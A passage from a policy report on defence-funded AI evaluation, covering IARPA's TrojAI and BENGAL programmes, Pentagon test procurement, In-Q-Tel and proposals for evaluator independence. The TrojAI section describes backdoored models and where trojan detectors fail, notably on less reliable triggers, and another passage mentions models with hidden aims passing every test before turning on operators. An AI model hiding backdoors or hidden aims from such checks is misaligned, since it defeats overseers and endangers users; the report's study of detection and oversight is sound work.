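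IARPA asked for software that could inspect a finished model and detect a trojan before anyone used it. Such software suits a buyer who gets a model from a supplier or the internet and can't see how it was trained. The main contracts went to the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the defence contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International, whose teams included several universities. Four other bodies did the testing: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

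The competing teams submitted their detectors as software, and the testers ran them on models that the teams had never seen. NIST posted scores on a public leaderboard and released datasets for outside researchers. The work began in 2020, and two years later IARPA extended it to cover removing trojans as well as finding them.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams settled on two main ways of finding trojans. The first looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. This is fast but works less well on large models. The second works backwards from the model's behaviour to reconstruct the trigger. It takes far more computing power but was probably the more successful method overall.

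Neither solved the problem for today's language models. Detectors tended to fit the models they were trained on too closely, and a method that worked on images often needed a lot of rework to handle text. Untampered models could also set off false alarms because they had learned misleading shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass. No team could guarantee that it had completely removed a trojan. The programme only evaluated models with up to about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

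In a round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated compromised models from clean ones perfectly, scoring 1 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5. But that round included only trojans that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. In a follow-up experiment, the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable trojans. The results varied widely, and in the worst case the detector did little better than guessing. The sample was small, and in an earlier round on question-answering models most detectors lost very little accuracy. Even so, a buyer who saw only the leaderboard would have trusted some of these detectors too much.

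The TrojAI report lists the programme's managers, its testers and the teams they tested as co-authors, which is unusual. They all had an interest in presenting TrojAI as a success, and at times they do, but they also describe its failures in detail. An intelligence agency can therefore fund AI testing and publish unwelcome results. Publishing them was probably easier here than it would be elsewhere, because the testers had made the compromised models themselves and no agency was waiting to use them.

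Reese, who managed TrojAI, told AFCEA (an association for military communications and intelligence professionals) that researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute had used its data to develop their own defence. But he and his co-authors say in the final report that they had hoped to involve the research community more than they did.

### BENGAL and the missing topic

IARPA's next programme, BENGAL, deals with faults that language models show in everyday use. The name stands for Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. In a draft call, IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), the agency asked for tools to find and correct four kinds of problem:

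- biases that could mislead an analyst;
- "hallucinations", or false statements with no basis in the source material;
- leaks of sensitive information, including secrets that someone could piece together from harmless facts;
- unreliable or deliberately corrupted sources.

DARPA had set the measure of success for AI Quantified, but IARPA told BENGAL bidders to propose their own. This suits a new field where nobody is sure what to measure, but it also lets a team choose a test it expects to pass. IARPA tried to prevent this by asking bidders to explain why their targets were hard to reach and to describe their tests clearly enough for others to repeat. An independent team would check the results three times in each 12-month phase. Bidders could not use classified data, so those working on leaks had to simulate a setting where some users have restricted access.

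The programme has since changed. A December 2023 fact sheet, IARPA's *BENGAL* (2023), listed all four topics and a 2024 start. In 2024, Hansen's *IARPA Advances BENGAL Program* quoted IARPA's director as saying that the agency had chosen its teams, and bias was still one of the topics. The current programme page, IARPA's *BENGAL*, gives a 2026 start and lists only three topics. Bias is no longer one of them, although the word remains in the programme's name. IARPA has also removed a line saying that intelligence applications must avoid "unwarranted biases and toxic outputs". The page gives no reason for the changes.

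The main contractors are Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California, and Los Alamos National Laboratory does the testing. None of them is a specialist AI evaluation firm. The work is due to last two years, so final results are not yet available.

### How the Pentagon's AI office buys tests

CDAO usually buys testing, whereas DARPA and IARPA sponsor research. CDAO needs to know, often quickly, whether the armed forces should use a particular system. An ordinary purchase, in which officials specify the work, advertise it and compare bids, can take many months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

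Defence agencies can save time by approving a pool of suppliers in advance and placing orders with them later. In February 2022 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which became part of CDAO that year, chose 79 suppliers for a pool offering AI testing. Their combined orders were capped at $249 million. A place in such a pool doesn't guarantee any work, so the cap is a poor guide to what a particular firm has earned.

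CDAO also uses an online catalogue, the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace. A company submits a five-minute video about its product, and assessors decide whether to list it. Pentagon buyers can then negotiate a contract with a listed company without holding another competition.

Supplier pools make it easier for a small testing firm to reach military customers. They also make the firm easier to replace, since an official who dislikes a harsh report can give the next order to another supplier without cancelling a contract. But the official could also use the pool to get a second opinion, which is harder when only one firm holds the contract.

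Other transaction agreements are contracts in the everyday sense, but they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most US government purchases. Congress allowed them partly to attract companies that would not accept the usual accounting and intellectual property terms. DARPA listed them among the possible arrangements for AI Quantified. IARPA is using them for five AI programmes it announced in April 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*.

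The Pentagon can use these agreements to pay for a prototype. If it chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can then award a production contract without inviting other bids. Much as with a Phase III small-business award, a firm with a modest first contract may therefore hope to win a far larger one.

The looser rules weaken a safeguard for independence. The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires officials to look for organisational conflicts of interest, where a contractor's other business could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. That requirement does not automatically apply to other transaction agreements, though officials can add equivalent terms if they think to do so. This matters in practice for CDAO, which in 2024 hired Scale AI, a company that also sells AI tools to the military, to develop a way of testing language models.

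### In-Q-Tel's shares

In-Q-Tel, which the CIA helped to set up in 1999, buys small, non-controlling stakes in young companies whose technology the CIA and other US agencies could use. It often also pays the company to adapt its product to an agency's needs. It may send an observer to the company's board, who attends meetings and sees board papers but cannot vote.

The work programme may influence a testing firm more than the shares do. Suppose In-Q-Tel owns 3 per cent of a firm and pays it $1 million to adapt its tools for an intelligence agency. The shares give In-Q-Tel almost no say in how the firm is run, but the paid work gives the firm a reason to please the agency. If In-Q-Tel also has a board observer, someone connected to the intelligence agencies may hear about the firm's other clients and what its tests found.

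In-Q-Tel also does some testing itself through its technical arm, IQT Labs, which has audited several AI tools, including the language model RoBERTa. Ari Chadda, a data scientist there, drew on this experience in *A Practitioner’s Perspective* (2023) to propose an "Evaluation Authority", a trusted organisation that would keep a set of secure tests and use them to set safety standards or rank models. It would run each model on unreleased datasets, combine the results and issue a red-team report. Keeping the data secret would stop developers from training their models to pass.

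Chadda compared this to *Consumer Reports*, the American magazine that tests household products. The magazine's reputation rests partly on refusing advertising from the companies it reviews. Chadda did not say who should run the authority, but In-Q-Tel would be an awkward choice because it would sometimes rank companies it partly owned against their competitors.

In-Q-Tel publishes a list of its portfolio companies but leaves some out. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that more than 100 of its roughly 325 investments had never been announced. An announcement by In-Q-Tel or the company can confirm that In-Q-Tel holds a stake in an AI testing firm, but a firm's absence from the list does not rule out a stake. A bank or hospital that wants to know about a firm's ties to In-Q-Tel would have to ask the firm directly about work programmes and board observers as well as shares.

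## The case for taking defence money and the case against

People on both sides want better tests of AI systems, but they disagree about what happens when an army pays for them. Supporters expect the Pentagon to fund research that companies neglect, because it needs dependable machines. Critics think the money will lower the standard for what counts as safe enough and keep the evidence from the public. Some also object to making any army's AI work better.

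### Research that companies neglect

DARPA makes an economic case for public money. AI companies compete mainly on their models' general ability, so they concentrate on improving it. A military buyer also needs a system that keeps working under enemy attack, acts faster than people can supervise it, runs alongside old equipment and satisfies the officials who certify it. Few other customers will pay much for these qualities. Through AI Forge, DARPA wants the government to pay for the early, risky work until AI companies see enough promise to invest in it themselves.

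One problem DARPA sets out is failures that emerge only after a long series of steps. For example, an AI agent planning deliveries might misread a document on Monday and so send a convoy to the wrong place on Friday. DARPA wants tools that can trace such a failure to its cause without looking inside the model, and that keep records others can check. Outside evaluators need these tools more than developers do, because they usually can't look inside the models they test, and they could use the tools for banks and hospitals as well as for the military. DARPA also wants ways to estimate the risk of rare disasters, which an average benchmark score tends to hide.

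One objection is that others already fund this field. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical research into understanding and controlling AI. It was willing to spend substantially more if it received enough good applications, which suggests that money was not the only constraint. Britain's civilian AI Security Institute supports work on predicting how models develop in training and steering them towards better-aligned results. AE Studio thinks the field is mainly short of engineers' time.

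DARPA's supporters can reply that civilian funders have little reason to fund research on, say, how a group of drones should keep operating after an enemy takes control of one. The economic argument is strong for problems like that, but it gives alignment researchers in general a weaker reason to take defence money, since donors and civilian agencies fund work on many of their questions.

### The military's need for reliable AI

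AE Studio makes the bolder claim that military needs will drive alignment research itself. It argues that the armed forces can't field a system that pursues hidden aims or becomes erratic in unfamiliar conditions, because such a system might pass every test and then act against its operators. Alignment researchers have long worried about this danger, and AE Studio thinks the Pentagon has the money and a pressing reason to deal with it, even if officials describe it differently. eMerge Americas, which organised a conference panel with AE Studio's chief executive and a DARPA office director, summed up the idea in *Military-Grade AI*: "Capability gets attention. Trust determines deployment." AE Studio markets alignment research to government and national security customers, so it stands to gain if they accept this argument.

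Official policy offers some support. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says one aim is for systems in the field to be robust, steerable and controllable. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* gives two former officials' assessments. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, reads it as making assurance a condition of the contract, so that agencies must test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off when it goes wrong. The government also plans a dedicated test range and independent evaluation. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, is less sure that the administration will do what it has written.

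Five months earlier, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon (also called the Department of War), had set different priorities. He wrote in his AI strategy for the department (2026) that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He counted testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and created a board that can waive requirements Congress has not written into law. He also wanted the armed forces to have the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. By comparison, a single red-team exercise in DARPA's SABER programme lasts nine months. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth named test and evaluation among the barriers he was "blowing up".

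Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* concludes that Hegseth measures success by how fast the military adopts AI, not by whether it works. That is slightly overstated, because Hegseth also asked for measures of how much AI helps missions. But he clearly thinks the Pentagon can field an imperfectly aligned system, and AE Studio's argument depends on the Pentagon being unable or unwilling to do so.

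The military's record also counts against AE Studio. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, cites a 2024 Bloomberg report on tools from Project Maven. Maven is the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in drone and satellite images. The tools correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent of the time in snow, while soldiers managed 84 per cent. Newer tools may do much better, but the military has used Maven to identify targets for strikes in several countries. An army can evidently use an unreliable system if it expects people to catch the mistakes.

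Supporters might answer that failures teach buyers to demand better tests. Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, had drones crash in separate Army and Air Force tests, and problems with its software contributed to a safety stand-down at a Navy exercise. Toh and Ayoub report that the company then acknowledged the importance of catching faults in controlled settings. But unlike a drone crash, which is hard to miss, hidden aims in a model might give no warning, so the Pentagon would have to pay people to look for a fault that had never caused it any trouble.

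### Who decides what is safe enough

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, worry about the standard that AI systems have to meet. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) starts from the risk threshold, the level of danger above which someone must act. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail, but they can't calculate how many deaths a society ought to accept.

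They take this division of labour from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered similar to the ordinary risks of living. He thought experts in a democracy should supply the estimates and leave the decision to others.

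Once a limit exists, engineers can test against it. One common scale has four levels. At the lowest, a safety function may fail between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than once in 10,000. Engineers then write a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a given job and setting.

Nobody has agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own limits while keeping the old vocabulary, which they call "safety revisionism". Some developers' safety cases, for example, are meant to show that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but the developers do not define a catastrophe or say what probability of one would be acceptable. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and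 respond, but in AI the term often means prompting a model until it produces something harmful. An official who knows these terms from their older use may approve a system that has never met the older standard.

The two authors also object to general benchmarks. Aviation regulators certify each aircraft design against requirements for its intended use, rather than applying one test to every kind of vehicle. By the same reasoning, a model's score on a set of puzzles is poor evidence that it can help choose targets. They criticise Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that studied how to evaluate large AI models for defence, for testing general capabilities instead of building on established military methods. The Pentagon ended the task force when it created a unit for rapid experimentation.

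Khlaaf and West argue that defence work makes all this worse because fear of losing a race with China becomes a reason to accept more risk. They point out that Starr developed his methods during a real nuclear arms race. They also argue that lower standards would weaken the armed forces, because commercial models introduce faults that an enemy can exploit. The damage could spread to policing, energy and border control, since military safety standards often influence civilian ones.

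Khlaaf and West want the Pentagon to keep its established testing standards and apply them to AI. This does not require testing firms to refuse the Pentagon's money. A firm could take a defence contract and meet their demands by testing a system for one stated use, against a limit that accountable public bodies had set. They would have more reason to object to a firm that ran a quick, general red-team exercise and sold the result as proof of safety.

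People who think the race with China is real can reply that delay is dangerous too. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* reports on a debate in which one team called technological inferiority the most dangerous risk of all, and preferred an imperfect strategy today to a perfect one tomorrow. If they are right, waiting for a safer system would also lead to deaths. Starr's method can take those deaths into account, since it weighs risks against benefits. But Khlaaf and West would still object to leaving that judgement to the people who build or sell the technology.

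Both sides can cite DARPA's plans for AI Forge. DARPA is looking for tests that predict performance in the field, which is close to what Khlaaf and West are asking for. But another of its challenges concerns systems that keep learning from new data in the field, where an enemy could gradually corrupt them. DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to solve the "profound security vulnerabilities". It has thus judged the trade-off before the researchers it pays have measured the danger. DARPA could fairly answer that it is only choosing a research problem, and that other officials will decide later whether to deploy anything.

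### Three black boxes

A legislature can't set sensible limits for systems it knows nothing about. Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar and former White House lawyer, described military AI as a "double black box" because even a model's makers may be unable to explain its output, and official secrecy hides how the government uses it. Toh and Ayoub build on this by adding commercial confidentiality as a third box, since a company that owns a system can limit what its military customer may examine or disclose.

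In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with Silicon Valley, reviewed how its contractors were following its guidelines for responsible AI. Contractors tended to leave sensitive information, and even basic details of how their algorithms worked, out of the required forms. The unit also found that the Pentagon lacked the people and tools to check compliance, so it relied on vendors to monitor themselves.

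Outsiders know even less, because public contract databases leave out classified contracts and seldom show whether a vendor delivered what it promised. The government also sometimes removes entries, as the Pentagon did with contracts for drone and satellite surveillance. About half of the Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements go to groups of companies, which do not always disclose all their members or how they divide the money. A hospital might therefore be unable to learn from public records that the firm testing its AI also works for the military.

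Toh and Ayoub accept that some military information has to stay secret, and ask only for basic facts: what the military uses AI for, whether anyone has tested it adequately, and what contractors do. Supporters of defence funding could argue that outside testers are part of the solution, because the Pentagon lacks the staff to examine these systems itself. Interpretability research might also make the models easier to understand, but it would not reveal a hidden contract.

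*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 2026 proposal that would make the defence secretary create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. The proposal might not cover small evaluation firms, and the public would not necessarily see what contractors report to the Pentagon.

### The AICRAFT exchange

In early 2026 AE Studio advertised AICRAFT, its DARPA-funded scheme for quick trials of research ideas, on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. Commenters were responding to an actual offer of money, and they raised several questions that are usually missing from the published arguments.

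A strongly anti-war reader objected that the offer had no place on a forum about AI safety. The reader argued that militaries are about the worst organisations to trust with AI because they set out to build dangerous systems. The reader also compared AE Studio to a petrochemical firm recruiting help with greener extraction at an environmental conference, and cited American actions in Iran and Venezuela as violations of international law.

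The most important point in the objection was that if alignment only makes an AI system do what its operator intends, aligning it to an army gives the army a more effective weapon. The reader wanted AI to have firm moral principles of its own, including a commitment to peace and lawful behaviour.

The government's plans partly support this. The National Science Foundation (NSF), DARPA's partner in AI Forge, says the programme is testing whether such research can speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. DARPA also wants ways to contain AI agents without making them less effective on a mission. Hegseth went further in the Department of War strategy, insisting on models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He would be unlikely to accept a model that refused to help plan a lawful attack because it valued peace.

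That leaves the law as the main restraint, but the privacy group EPIC doubts even that. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it says the June memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

A good answer to the objection is that commanders can also stop a weapon they can control. Better control could prevent an attack on the wrong building, but it could also make an attack on the intended one more likely to succeed. People who mainly fear accidents will welcome the research, but those more worried about what armies do on purpose may not.

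Mike Vaiana of AE Studio gave a different answer. He sympathised with the reader, and recalled refusing to take part in an experiment on a living fly because he couldn't be sure it wasn't suffering. But he pointed out that AICRAFT belongs to category 6.1, the Pentagon's label for basic research, and likened it to work the NSF funds. DARPA pays for more applied work under categories 6.2 and 6.3. He argued that someone could share all the reader's values and still have no reason to oppose AICRAFT unless they wanted to halt all basic research on alignment.

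The category shows how far the research is from a product, but not who hopes to use it. AE Studio had promoted AICRAFT by citing the military's need for reliable AI. In *Announcing the Next Phase of AI Forge* (2026), where it passed on a letter from DARPA's Matthew Marge, the company called that programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into "government and military applications". Vaiana's comparison with civilian science would be stronger if everyone could use AICRAFT's results.

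Another participant argued against refusing defence money. The Pentagon will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, this person said, so refusing only leaves those systems with fewer and worse safeguards. They said the objector was putting avoiding complicity ahead of consequences, when the real test was whether the research would make a catastrophe less likely. They also dismissed AI with moral principles as a wish rather than a technical proposal. That dismissal was too quick, since developers do train models to follow written principles, however imperfectly.

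A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic supports the first step of this argument. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. The refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from buying AI, although Horowitz doubts that the country gains from losing access to Anthropic's talent and technology.

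It is harder to show that refusing defence money makes the Pentagon's systems less safe. For that to be true, the people who refuse would have to be difficult to replace, and their work would have to reach the systems that soldiers use. They could well be difficult to replace, because so few people evaluate the most capable models. But a researcher who turns down defence money can take a civilian grant and publish the same method, which the Pentagon can then use for free. In that case, refusing harms safety less than the participant feared, but it is also less effective at keeping the work out of military hands than the objector might hope.

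Another reader asked who would judge the proposals, who would decide whether to expand the programme, and what those people believed about alignment. The reader argued that a funder who wants today's language models to be more reliable will choose different projects from one who expects AI systems to surpass human programmers, or one who wants to replace language models with something safer. Researchers could end up working towards a funder's goal without being told what it was.

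Vaiana replied that AE Studio would do the judging, but he hesitated to specify what it was looking for because he wanted many kinds of idea. He did not say in his reply who at DARPA would decide on expansion, or what that person hoped for. Vaiana has also posted a call for another government-funded programme with the same two-week format. Proposals for that programme must address one of six questions that AE Studio chose, so applicants can at least see the agenda before they apply.

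The last question was who would own the results. AE Studio had promised each researcher a final report, but a reader pointed out that much of the value of such work is in the code and data. If a trial produced a better way to train a controllable model, would it belong to the researcher, AE Studio or the government, and what would the researcher have to do to publish it? AE Studio's advertisement mentioned a subcontract but gave no terms for ownership or publication, so an applicant could not tell how closely AICRAFT resembled an ordinary science grant.

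### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no evidence will persuade a committed pacifist to help an army. But much of it depends on matters that people could investigate:

- whether good research on reliability would go unfunded if the military did not pay for it;
- how often the Pentagon delays or rejects an AI system because of a bad test result;
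- whether researchers who refuse defence money change what the armed forces use, or only who gets the contract;
- whether testers with military funding accept higher risks than other testers do for comparable systems;
- how much defence-funded research becomes public, and whether civilian users benefit from it as much as the military does.

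## Whether rules can protect independence whoever pays

A third view of defence money starts from the fact that every payer wants something. A developer wants a clean report before a launch, a donor wants work on the risks it worries about, and a defence ministry may want a system in the field soon. A tester that turns down one kind of money will usually need another payer, who wants something else. People who hold this view look at four powers that can come with payment: picking the tester, setting the questions, deciding what the tester may publish, and cutting off the money. Kalkar and colleagues describe the aim this way: "Those who pay for evaluations do not control them." If rules could take all four powers away from the payer, a firm that relied on Pentagon contracts could still be trustworthy.

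Several groups have proposed such rules since December 2025. Nearly all had AI companies in mind, so it is unclear how well their rules would restrain an army.

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* states that Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, founded the network and chairs it. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

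Part of AEF-1 covers evaluators' working conditions, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The evaluator must at least be able to send the system any queries it likes. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

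The standard also requires that the company providing the system has not exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator. People who own shares in the company, or whose immediate family does, should not work on the evaluation.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these rules are far too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that one checklist question covers only staff who work for the provider or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. During METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still correctly answer "No". METR disclosed the talks separately, though the checklist did not require it. By comparison, the scientific journal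 *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Another gap is that AEF-1 doesn't stop a firm from assessing a competitor of one of its investors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an interpretability company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would only require Goodfire to disclose it. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their clinical guidelines. A panellist with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

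Bak-Coleman's point about job offers also applies to defence money, though he does not discuss it. A small firm waiting to hear about a Phase III award is in much the same position as an evaluator waiting to hear about a job. A checklist that records only current ties would miss both the pending award and the pending job.

Bak-Coleman's earlier *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that many of the Forum's members were built up with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, and that people often move between these organisations and the AI industry. If this is right, the payers these organisations know best are AI companies and philanthropists, which might help explain why so little of the standard deals with governments.

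### Disclosure, standard terms and cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from "commercial or political influence", which in principle includes pressure from a ministry. Their paper recommends three safeguards:

- auditors must disclose their financial relationships;
- all audits follow standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor;
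- people moving between auditing and the AI industry, in either direction, wait out a cooling-off period.

The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Disclosure would reveal a defence contract as readily as a commercial one, but the other two safeguards would need rewriting. A cooling-off period between auditing and industry would not apply to an officer who runs a testing programme and then joins one of the firms the programme paid. Standard contract terms would help only if the Pentagon, which normally writes its own, accepted them.

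Two of the paper's other recommendations could raise the quality of audits, but would also give government more influence over auditors. The first is that governments should require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, which would make them a large source of demand for auditors' work. The second is a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", whose standards would need final government approval.

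### Credit ratings and the fund administrator

Kalkar and colleagues make the fullest proposal for separating payment from control, and they cite the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. Before the crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them, and investors relied on the grades. A bank that failed to get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could take the same bundle to another, so strict agencies risked losing business. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and these securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

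The government had designated these agencies, but that did not keep them honest while banks could still choose among them. Several American states are now creating schemes to designate AI verifiers, and these schemes could have the same weakness.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. Suppose a company sells an AI tutor to schools. The law would require it to pay an evaluation fee, set on a sliding scale, into a pooled fund. A fund administrator that neither companies nor evaluators help to govern would invite bids. Each bidder would submit a plan stating the question, the version of the tutor, the methods and the evidence it needs. A committee would rule out technically weak plans before comparing prices, and would rotate the work or hold a competition if several bidders qualified. The tutor company could object that an evaluator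 had a conflict of interest or lacked the skills, but it couldn't choose another one.

The administrator would pay evaluators as they reached agreed milestones, whatever the result. Evaluators would get no bonus for a pass or for finding more faults. The administrator would not see the findings. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

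How well a pooled fund protects independence depends on who runs it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also proposes a common fund, but suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should convene the founding members and provide the first money. No company could then punish a tester on its own, but the industry as a whole might still be able to if its members also controlled later payments.

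Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board over six years. Meta can't take that money back, but the board needs further payments from Meta to continue after the money runs out. A tester with a fixed DARPA contract similarly depends on DARPA if it wants another one.

One precedent in the proposal, the Health Effects Institute, has a government funder. The institute studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee and review the research, independently of each other and of both sponsors. The sponsors' interests are also partly opposed, since one regulates the other, so neither could easily influence the findings without the other noticing. A testing firm paid only by the Pentagon has no second sponsor to notice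 such influence.

Kalkar and colleagues also worry about political pressure. They suggest that the body deciding who qualifies as an evaluator might be better outside government, where changes of administration would affect it less. But they leave political and ideological conflicts of interest to further research, because these are harder to identify than a shareholding.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

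An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence that changing who picks and pays an auditor can change what the auditor reports. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the experiment, which tested a different system.

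Working with the state's pollution regulator, the four economists randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of roughly equal size. One group continued to hire its own auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of these factories. In the second and final year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy.

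Under the old system, auditors hired by the factories reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. The factories then polluted less, evidently because honest reports made the regulator's limits harder to ignore. The reduction was 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants, and most of it came from the worst polluters.

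The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses largely as a package, so the 80 per cent figure is not the effect of central payment alone. An auditor who expects someone to repeat the measurement has a good reason to be honest whoever pays.

The results strongly support using the fund administrator where many AI companies currently choose their own testers, but they are weaker evidence about a single government buyer. In Gujarat, the factories wanted good reports and the regulator wanted accurate ones, so the new system took the choice of auditor away from the factories, which had the most to hide. When the Pentagon pays for a test of a system it hopes to use, it wants both a good report and an accurate one. A central fund inside the department would change little if its staff had the same deadline as the people buying the system.

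In a closer parallel, each Pentagon office that wants a system would take the place of a factory, and a separate office would assign testers at random and pay them from its own budget. This might well protect testers from one impatient programme manager, but it would not protect them from a defence secretary who wanted every office to move faster.

Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable testers. Few people evaluate the most capable models, and fewer could work on classified systems. Repeat measurements are harder too, because two competent teams attacking the same AI system may find different faults, whereas two teams sampling the same chimney should get similar readings. A second team could still check that the first had run the tests it described and scored them correctly. This would work with a single government payer, provided the second team's next contract didn't depend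 on agreeing with the first.

### Who designs the test and who controls its resources

Besides money, a tester needs computing power, data and access to the model, and whoever supplies these may be able to withdraw them. Adan and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of authority. *Design authority* is the power to decide what to test and how, including which harms count, which tasks to use and how to score the answers. *Infrastructure authority* is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access the test depends on.

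Kenya's AI safety institute took part in a 2025 exercise that several countries ran together. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated material into Kiswahili, but one of the lead institutes ran the tasks with its own scoring tools. Kenya's staff were co-authors of the final report, but nothing in the public record shows that Kenya could have repeated the test by itself.

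Under the framework, an evaluator has authority over its resources if it controls them for the whole funded period and the supplier can't withdraw them at will. Adan and colleagues therefore count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own, but say an evaluator that relies on a company's free computing credits has only partial authority. They then look at the terms of access and at whether the test is good enough for its purpose. Finally, they judge independence by whether the evaluator can choose its targets, publish freely, keep testing as new models appear and look for embarrassing faults without losing its resources.

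The paper applies this to 12 African evaluation projects. Design authority alone never gave the African participants more than partial independence. The only two projects that reached a high level of independence also controlled their resources: a Ugandan project with a foundation grant and a South African university project that relied mainly on its own hardware. The paper acknowledges that this pattern is partly a matter of definition, because it counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Poverty is not the whole explanation, since Canada also had no documented role in running models in the international exercises.

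Adan and colleagues do not discuss defence contractors, so applying their framework to one goes beyond their findings. Kitware, the testing company in DARPA's AI Quantified programme, is a useful case because DARPA published many of the terms.

DARPA holds most of the design authority. It chose the problem, divided the work into levels and set the 5 per cent pass mark before hiring anyone. Kitware decides a good deal within those limits, because it builds the testing toolkit and defines how the theorists' software connects to it.

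Kitware has only partial control of its resources. The programme uses openly available models, so no developer can punish Kitware by withdrawing access, which is an advantage over testers who need a company's permission. But the money comes from DARPA, and the government can usually end a federal contract for its own convenience, paying for the work already done. If Kitware's contract has such a clause, Kitware lacks the control over its funding that a philanthropic grant would give it.

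The terms of access and the quality of the tests look better. Kitware has three years, whereas outside testers of commercial models often get only days. The tests suit DARPA's aim of checking the theories, but they would be less suitable for deciding whether a particular hospital or army unit should use a model.

Under this framework, Kitware is therefore partly independent. It can look for failures without much fear, but it can't freely choose a new subject and may not be able to continue once the contract ends. Its right to publish depends on terms that DARPA's call does not set for every contractor.

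Kitware has less control in DARPA's SABER programme. Companies supply attack tools, while a government team runs the exercises and measures the effects on military vehicles that Kitware doesn't own. Kitware's position looks much like Kenya's. Adan and colleagues call such an arrangement "extractive collaboration". The label applies even to a $4 million contract, because their framework measures control rather than pay.

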